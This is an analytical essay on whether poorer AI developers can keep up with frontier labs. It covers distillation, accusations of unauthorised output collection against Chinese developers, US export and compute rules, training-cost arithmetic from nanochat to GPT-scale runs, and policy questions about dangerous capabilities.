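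This evidence shows that methods spread, but not that their spread favors poorer developers. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning training within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, one of OpenAI's richest rivals benefited from o1's example well before DeepSeek released anything comparable. Rich companies also read what DeepSeek publishes, and researchers move between richer and poorer developers in both directions.

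Copying also takes time. A developer who understands a new method on the day of its release may still need a three-month training run to use it, and the leader keeps working during those months. Copying also hasn't saved MiniMax and Zhipu much experimentation, judging by their spending. Ho cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by other firms with similar technology was associated with a 2–3% rise in a company's market value. Market value is a poor measure of model quality, but the result gives no reason to think that copying could replace nine-tenths of a developer's compute.

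### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation has the best claim to favor followers, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The developer starts with a pretrained model, the *student*, and a large collection of questions. It sends the questions to a stronger model, the *teacher*, and saves the answers. It may discard answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run. Then it trains the student to predict each saved answer y to its question x, one token at a time, by reducing the loss

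$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a teacher model adds up the multiples of 7 below 100, leaves out 98, and then corrects the mistake. Reinforcement learning could reward a student model for this kind of self-correction only after the student had produced it by chance. In distillation, the student trains on the teacher's written-out correction and gets a training signal at every token.

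Strictly speaking, distillation means training a student model on the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token it chose. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's finished text, but training on that text is now called distillation too.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models, using about 800,000 examples averaging roughly 5,000 tokens, or about 4 billion tokens in total. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, one pass over them takes about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the model with 14 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining that model took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 5,000 times as much. The calculation leaves out the compute that went into R1, which a follower does not have to repeat.

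Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on the science questions in GPQA:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
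| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of the teacher's score on MATH. On GPQA it keeps far less than it seems to, because each question has four options and guessing alone gives 25%. It scores 9 points above guessing, while R1 scores 46 above. Small students can imitate a way of working through standard problems, but they have little room for knowledge of chemistry or biology, and they fall apart on AIME, which is harder than MATH. (The two smallest also started from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, which must have helped them on MATH.)

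How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. Ho finds that distilled models need several times less pretraining compute on GPQA and several orders of magnitude less on MATH. He has only indirect evidence for broad ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was just one part of its recipe. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini, which Ho treats as a distilled model, in only about 56% of comparisons. This understates the gap, because GPT-5 mini trails by 4.4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or three to four months of progress at the recent rate.

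From this, Ho guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. He also lists reasons why distillation may fall short. Distilled models may do better on the tests than on anything else. Leaders can reserve their best models for themselves or for chosen customers. A follower that wants strong reasoning in many settings probably still has to run its own reinforcement learning, as Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects AI, has argued. Ho's estimate seems reasonable, but it rests on a few comparisons in different units, and a factor of 2 would fit them about as well as a factor of 5.

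### Accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of getting around this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them run by resellers. The company says it identified the developers from internet addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The token counts below assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure that Ho takes from Lambert:

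| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | What they were after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding, tool use |

The three cases differ greatly in size. MiniMax's 130 billion tokens would be over 30 times what DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models, and Lambert thinks even 100 billion could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's 1.5 billion would be less than half of what it used for that distillation, so Claude's answers alone are unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's progress. DeepSeek may also have drawn on other models. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions and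 systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

Anthropic goes further and says that the rapid progress of these developers depends "in significant part" on American models. Its traffic records can show that somebody collected its models' answers, but not how much those answers improved other models. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports export controls, which look more effective if distillation explains why Chinese models are good.

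The dispute became political over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports.

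Both could be right, because a model can have a new architecture and still learn from another model's answers. According to Raschka, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before Moonshot released K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable 5's answers came too late to shape K3's pretraining, but they could have been useful in post-training.

In September, Anthropic raised its count of suspicious exchanges to nearly 200 million and named Alibaba and Zhipu as well as Moonshot, The Business Times reports. Several American agencies issued a joint warning the same month. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to the state newspaper article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The technique is indeed common, and Anthropic itself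 calls it legitimate and says that leading developers distill their own models. It objects to the use of false accounts and violations of terms of service.

A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distillation from American models had become mainstream in Chinese industry (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). According to the article, distillation isn't illegal. In talks in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

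### What Washington has done

The American government has tried to act against distillation without restricting open models in general. It defended open-weight models the same week it accused Moonshot, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Mozilla's chief technology officer writes that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that distill covertly and on an industrial scale. He also suggested they could be added to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them.

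Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has covered foreign data centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already doing this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The department will decide case by case.

Followers seem to be under pressure from limits on both distillation and computing power. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late partly because American developers have got better at blocking distillation, and that the chip rule could delay it into 2027. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. If it loses all of that, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times. These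 accounts are anonymous, and a company that misses a deadline has an incentive to blame the US government.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation should affect Chinese developers sooner, because they interfere with the post-training behind intermediate releases. He said limits on computing power should matter more for the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

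### Two explanations for a steady lag

By Epoch AI's measure, open models were about three months behind the most capable models between 2023 and late 2025, and about four months behind in early 2026. People who think methods spread quickly see this as confirmation because followers have kept pace, but those who think computing power determines who can build capable AI can point out that followers still haven't caught up.

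The same lag fits both explanations numerically. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year (5-fold from compute and 3-fold from better methods), four months of progress is worth a factor of 15^(1/3), or about 2.5. A follower could fall short by that factor in very different ways:

$$\frac{10}{4} = 2.5 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 3^{10/12} \approx 2.5$$

On the left, the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, gets new methods immediately, and recovers a factor of 4 through distillation. On the right, it has as much compute as the leader but uses methods that are ten months old. In both cases, the lag stays at four months while those conditions last.

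Individual models give mixed evidence on how much training compute a follower needs to catch up. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and less than six months after GPT-5 it came within two points of OpenAI's model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 11 times as much compute. If that is roughly right, a follower can make up for a tenfold shortage in training compute given half a year. Amazon's Ergo suggests that a company with plenty of compute can also lag, since Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centers and trails further behind than Moonshot. However, nobody outside Amazon knows how much of its compute it used for Ergo.

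Neither case contradicts Ho, whose claim is about competing at the frontier. By the time Kimi K2.5 got close to GPT-5, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. Copying and distillation depend on what a leader has already shown or sold, so they can shorten a follower's delay but not eliminate it. It has been possible to stay within six months of the frontier despite the tenfold gap, but Ho's conclusion looks right on present evidence for developers who want to lead, unless a poorer one invents something as significant as reasoning models.

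Ho expects that the compute gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and may widen, as American companies build data centers that Chinese ones can't match. If compute determines how quickly followers catch up, the lag should then grow. The Commerce Department's rule could provide a sharper test by cutting some followers' compute within a few months. But American companies are tightening their defenses against distillation at the same time, so if Moonshot's Kimi K4 arrives late and further behind, researchers will have to work out whether the rule or the defenses were responsible. Comparing Moonshot with Chinese developers that rent less computing power abroad would help separate the two effects.

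## What can be built on each budget

Newcomers budget in dollars rather than FLOP, so whether they can afford to reproduce an old model or follow a new one depends partly on the cost of renting computing power.

### From operations to dollars

To get the rent for a training run, divide its compute C by the speed s at which a chip really works, convert the seconds to hours, and multiply by the hourly price p:

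$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{3600\,s} \times p$$

An H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which would keep one chip busy for 2.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 58,000 hours (more than six years). At $2 an hour, that costs about $117,000. A thousand chips would finish in about two and a half days.

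Renters now usually pay more than $2 an hour. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40%, and attributed the rise to demand for Anthropic's models, growing use of open models, and AI companies spending newly raised capital. By mid-October, an index of transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The 7-billion-parameter model would cost about $160,000 at the first price and $206,000 at the second. Long contracts only delay the increase. Customers renewing multiyear rentals of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, have agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

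The formula covers one successful run and leaves out failed runs, experiments, data and salaries. Two researchers at $100,000 each would cost more in a year than the $160,000 run. The three companies that Denain and Wu studied spent only 10% to 23% of their research compute on final runs. At those rates, a project with a $160,000 final run would use $0.7 million to $1.6 million of compute in total. Someone who follows a published recipe closely should need far fewer experiments than those companies did.

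Here is the same calculation for some other models, at $2.74 an hour:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Rent for the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, first version | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 28 | $76 |
| 7B model from *DataComp-LM*, 140 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 4,100 | $11,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 730,000 | $2 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 million | $11 million |
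| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $12 million |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 26 million | $72 million |
| GPT-5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 44 million | $120 million |

These prices are notional because several developers used their own chips and some ran them less efficiently. The compute figures for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates, and the one for GPT-5 is speculative. Those for Olmo 3 and Apertus come from the 6ND rule.

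### A hundred dollars

nanochat is the program with which Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2 for $73. According to the programmer Simon Willison, in *nanochat*, it has about 8,000 lines of code, which cover everything from training the model to a web page for chatting with it. Karpathy suggested renting a machine with eight H100s for about $24 an hour. Four hours, or about $100, produced a model that could hold a conversation, though Willison called the sample he saw only "almost coherent". Twelve hours produced something slightly better than GPT-2.

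A few months later, Karpathy could train a model better than GPT-2 in 3.04 hours. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that many of the improvements came from the code of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, so the contest's techniques soon became part of a program that anyone can use. The leaderboard reproduced on Mintlify, a site that hosts software documentation, shows two further records, and the faster is 2.76 hours. One came from doing some of the arithmetic with only 8 bits per number, and the other from processing a million tokens between updates to the model.

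nanochat also makes most of the decisions that used to require experience. Users choose the number of layers, about 26 for a model as good as GPT-2, and the program calculates the width of the network, the learning rate and the length of training. The documentation in one copy of nanochat puts the cost as low as $15 on a *spot instance*, spare capacity that a cloud company can take back at any time.

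The result is good for learning how language models work and little else. The documentation on Mintlify compares the model's abilities to those of a "kindergartener". On the 22 tests used in *DataComp-LM*, GPT-2 scored 25.7 and the paper's own 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.1. The final run for the 7-billion-parameter model would now cost about $11,000. Neither model is close to a current chatbot, so this budget meets only the goal of reproducing an earlier capability, in this case a rather old one.

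A small budget goes further if the task is narrow. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone. Pilz and colleagues expect more such projects as training gets cheaper, because small groups and individuals have a wider range of interests than companies do.

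### A public institution

Ai2, the nonprofit behind Olmo 3, trained the 32-billion-parameter version on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Renting the computing power for that run would cost about $2 million, which a large research grant could cover but few university departments could afford. Olmo 3 was competitive with the best open models of its size when it came out, and because Ai2 released the whole recipe, later teams can skip many of the experiments.

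The Swiss national model, Apertus, was a bigger project. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. The team used a taxpayer-funded public supercomputer, so it didn't need to find $12 million to rent computing power.

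By these figures, Apertus took about one and a half times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1, but R1 is much better at mathematics and programming. This is partly because the Swiss team had different aims, which included serving small languages and excluding websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. The team also used a dense design, and its first release lacked the kind of reasoning training R1 is known for. A public body can evidently pay for a training run as large as a leading Chinese developer's, but it also has to match that developer's model design and training methods to get similar results.

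### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's technical report for V3 gives a training cost of $5.576 million. The company multiplied 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The GPUs were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle long passages took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

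The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, though many people took it for the cost of catching up with OpenAI. It also excludes salaries and the price of the cluster. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for almost two months, but a company that buys chips pays the full price even if it needs them only briefly for one model.

DeepSeek's published figure for R1, from 2025, is $294,000, which covers 147,000 chip-hours, again at $2 each. About 101,000 of those hours were used to train R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason without worked examples. Another 41,000 were used to train R1 itself, and the rest to produce training examples. R1 was built on a finished V3, so someone without such a model would have to add the $5.6 million, for a total of about $5.9 million. If DeepSeek divided its compute as MiniMax and Zhipu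 did, the whole program would have used roughly $26–48 million of compute, but this is a guess because nobody outside the company knows the proportions.

Even the larger figure is small compared with what American companies spend, and the 2026 cases look similar. The computing power for the final training run of Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 within six months, would cost about $11 million to rent. So a company with tens of millions of dollars for compute, good engineers and access to other developers' methods and models can follow the leading developers fairly closely.

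Such a company may get less for its money in China. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $600,000 internationally but reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in one recent month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. At that price, $28 million buys 10 racks instead of 46.

### Billions

OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra. At the October price of an H100, 100,000 chips would cost $6.6 million a day, so a 90-day run would cost about $590 million. The true cost could be much higher or lower, because OpenAI hasn't said how long the run took, and newer chips cost more per hour but do more work.

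That is still only part of what a frontier developer spends. Anthropic spent roughly $4.5 million an hour on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which equals the combined published cost of V3 and R1 about every 80 minutes. Much of that money went to serving customers, an expense that a newcomer without customers would not have. The newcomer would still have to pay for the final training run and the experiments before it, and nobody has yet led the frontier on a budget of tens of millions of dollars.

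### Adapting and running someone else's model

Adapting a model costs far less than training one. At the October price, distilling R1 into a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba would cost about $650 per pass over the training examples. Alibaba had already paid for that model's pretraining, which took about $3 million worth of compute.

Running a model is a separate expense, even when the weights are free. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.56 terabytes at about 4.5 bits each. Holding them would take 20 H100s with 80 GB of memory each, leaving almost no room for the keys and values that the model stores as it runs. The configuration Mozilla lists has 64 or more accelerators. Renting 64 H100s would cost $175 an hour, or about $1.5 million a year.

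A company can spread this cost over thousands of users, but an individual can't. Moonshot has the same problem on a larger scale. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its models. Even at the H100 price, renting 8,000 chips would cost about $190 million a year, many times the rent for K2.5's final training run.

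By contrast, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter and fits on one H100, which rents for about $24,000 a year. At 4 bits it takes up 13.5 GB, and Willison has written about running a Qwen 3.8 model of that size on his laptop. Open models that run on less hardware perform worse. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, the best open model that runs on one GPU trailed the top of the Artificial Analysis index by 23 points, and the best that runs on a single server trailed by ten.

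Most people who use a large open model therefore pay someone else to run it. Mozilla found that the best open model trailed the leading closed model by three points at 60% of the price. Using models has also become cheaper, even as chip rents have risen. Observer quotes Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, as saying that prices per token fell nearly 60% between May and November 2026. But users who rely on a host are exposed to its price increases. In August, DeepSeek more than doubled what it charges for output.

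Developers face other obstacles besides hardware. In a 2026 survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, the most common complaint was high infrastructure or compute costs, but only 27% named it. Nearly as many named security and compliance, maintenance, or the difficulty of deployment. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the gap was no smaller at larger companies. Mozilla concludes that better tools would help more than bigger budgets. That fits the survey, though Mozilla promotes open AI and has reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the models.

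### Two budgets and a threefold gain

All of these prices will change as methods and chips improve. Pilz and colleagues model this in two steps. The price of hardware determines how many operations an investment i buys, and the quality of methods determines what performance p those operations produce:

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

An improvement in either step lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect) and raises the performance that a given budget can buy (the performance effect).

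Suppose one developer has $100 million for a training run and another has $10 million. A certain capability would cost $240 million to train today, so neither can afford it. Methods then improve threefold each year, both developers get every improvement, and their budgets stay the same. The last two columns show what each budget can buy, in terms of what the same model would have cost in year 0:

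| Year | Cost of the capability | What $100 million buys | What $10 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $240 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| 1 | $80 million | $300 million | $30 million |
| 2 | $27 million | $900 million | $90 million |
| 3 | $9 million | $2,700 million | $270 million |

The richer developer gets the capability in year 1 and the poorer one in year 3. By year 3, the richer one can train a model that would have cost $2.7 billion in year 0, and may have found several capabilities that the poorer one still can't afford. Someone with $1 million would have to wait until year 5. They might wait longer in practice, because some of the most important methods have helped small training runs less than large ones.

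Budgets also change, and a leader's spending can grow while its older models become cheaper to match. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a claim by Mosaic that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price two years later. By 2023 OpenAI had reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, about 20 times the GPT-3 estimate. If the richer developer in the example doubled its budget every year, it would have $800 million in year 3, and its advantage would grow from 10-fold to 80-fold.

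The rise in chip rents in 2026 works against both effects. Pilz and colleagues assume that hardware gets cheaper, as it had for years, with computation per dollar doubling about every two years. If rents instead rise 40% in a year when methods improve threefold, the capability costs $112 million in year 1 rather than $80 million, slightly more than the richer developer can afford.

A short head start can be worth a lot. Models sometimes become useful for a task suddenly, as when chatbots began to write coherently. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest investors may then face little competition until others can afford to enter the market. By then customers may have built their work around the first product. In trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a slightly better model may be enough to win even after everyone has a good one. For people who only want the capability,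 it costs less every year, whether or not they ever catch up with the largest investors.

### When the capability is dangerous

The same arithmetic applies to finding security holes in software or helping to design a biological weapon, so the largest developers will probably encounter these capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues see an opportunity in this, because governments can watch a few companies more easily than thousands, and the companies can warn others and prepare defenses before the capability spreads. This only works if somebody notices the capability in time, and developers have often learned what their models could do only after releasing them.

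The two-year warning period in the example can be much shorter, because people can use a model without training it. A developer that sells access through its own servers can refuse dangerous requests or close an account, but it can't take back weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. Open models are within months of the best closed ones, so publication spreads a new capability much sooner than falling training costs do. The cost of the hardware needed to run a large model stops few serious attackers. At the October price, renting 64 H100s costs about $4,200 a day, which would keep out a teenager but not a criminal group or a government.

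Defenders could have a lasting advantage in contests that the better model wins. A large developer could use its newest model to find and fix security holes before weaker models can exploit them, and could run many more copies than an attacker can. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work in biology, where even an excellent model of proteins may not quickly produce a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design.

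Some dangerous models may never need a large budget. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they mention specialised biological models as an exception. The first version of DeepMind's AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which would cost about $190 at the October price. Rules that apply only to the biggest training runs wouldn't cover a harmful model of that size.
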